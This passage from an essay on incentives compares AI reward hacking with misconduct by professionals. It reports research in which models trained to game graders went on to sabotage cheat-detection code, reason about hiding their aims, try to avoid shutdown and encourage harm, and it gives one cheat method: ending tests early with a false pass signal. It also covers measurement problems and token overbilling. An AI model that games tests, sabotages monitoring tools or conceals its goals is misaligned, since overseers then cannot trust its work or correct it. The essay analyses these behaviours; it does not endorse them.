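In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting how its work would be graded. The tasks were short and harmless, such as writing poems and simple computer functions. The models then gamed scores in new settings and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as fantasising about setting up a dictatorship, encouraging users to poison their husbands and trying to avoid being shut down.

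Those models were trained to imitate examples of gaming. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Anthropic, used a method closer to ordinary training. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those cheats earned rewards. One cheat ended the test program early with a signal that every test had passed.

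When the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on every misalignment test the researchers used. When they asked it to work on code for a tool to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. The tools it produced were only 65% as effective as those from a model that had not learned to cheat. Half of its responses to questions about its goals included reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misconduct remained when it carried out tasks on its own.

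The researchers then tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. This is probably because a model rewarded for forbidden cheating also learns a more general disposition to act against people's wishes, whereas a model rewarded for permitted cheating learns only to cheat in that way. Similarly, someone who learns to bluff at poker doesn't usually become less honest at work.

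Permission to cheat did not make the programs better, so a developer who wants working code still has to fix the tests. The experiment also made cheating unusually likely by describing the methods beforehand and choosing tasks where they worked. It is good evidence that misconduct can spread in this way, but it doesn't show how often this happens in models that companies release.

The studies of financial advisers found that misconduct spread from one person to another. They did not test whether an adviser who games a sales target becomes more dishonest with his family. A manager who knew only the research on professionals might therefore treat a gamed score as an isolated problem, when in a model it could be an early sign of other problems.

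Gaming also makes capability harder to measure. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", meaning how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it counted cheating, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length. It completes 40 honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails the other 40. Its success rate is 60% if the cheats count as successes, 40% if they count as failures and 50% if the tester discards them. A company that wants finished work should count cheats as failures, but this could understate the model's ability, since it might have completed some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. The Texarkana contractors' results had the same defect, since nobody could tell how much the pupils would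 have learned if their teachers had not taught them the answers.

### Billing by the token

Companies that sell access to AI models often charge by the token, which gives them an incentive much like that of an attorney who charges by the page. In this case, the comparison with professionals doesn't depend on assumptions about a model's motives, because the people who set prices and report usage work for a firm that earns more when customers pay for more tokens.

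Velasco, Tsirtsis, Okati and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, show that such a firm can gain by misreporting the number of tokens, because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A model might produce "settlement" as one token, and the firm could report it as two, "settle" and "ment". The customer would see the same word and could not prove that the bill was too high. Overcharging without arousing suspicion would be harder if the firm had to disclose more about how the model produced the text, but the researchers developed a method that still made it profitable. They did not accuse any firm of overcharging.

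One proposal is to charge for AI output in proportion to the number of characters. The bill would then be the same however a word was split into tokens, and a firm could set its prices to keep its average profit margin. But the firm could still profit from a longer answer, so the proposal has the same limit as Egerton's fifteen-line rule for copied sheets in Chancery.

The developer's incentive depends on how the customer pays. If the baker has a monthly subscription, a two-page answer earns her chatbot's developer no more than a three-sentence one and costs more to produce. The developer would then have a reason to keep answers short, like the Scottish solicitors on a fixed fee, and might save money by leaving out something she needed. A company that pays by the token might instead be charged for length it didn't need. It may be able to count the tokens if the developer discloses them, but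 it will often struggle to judge whether the task required so many.
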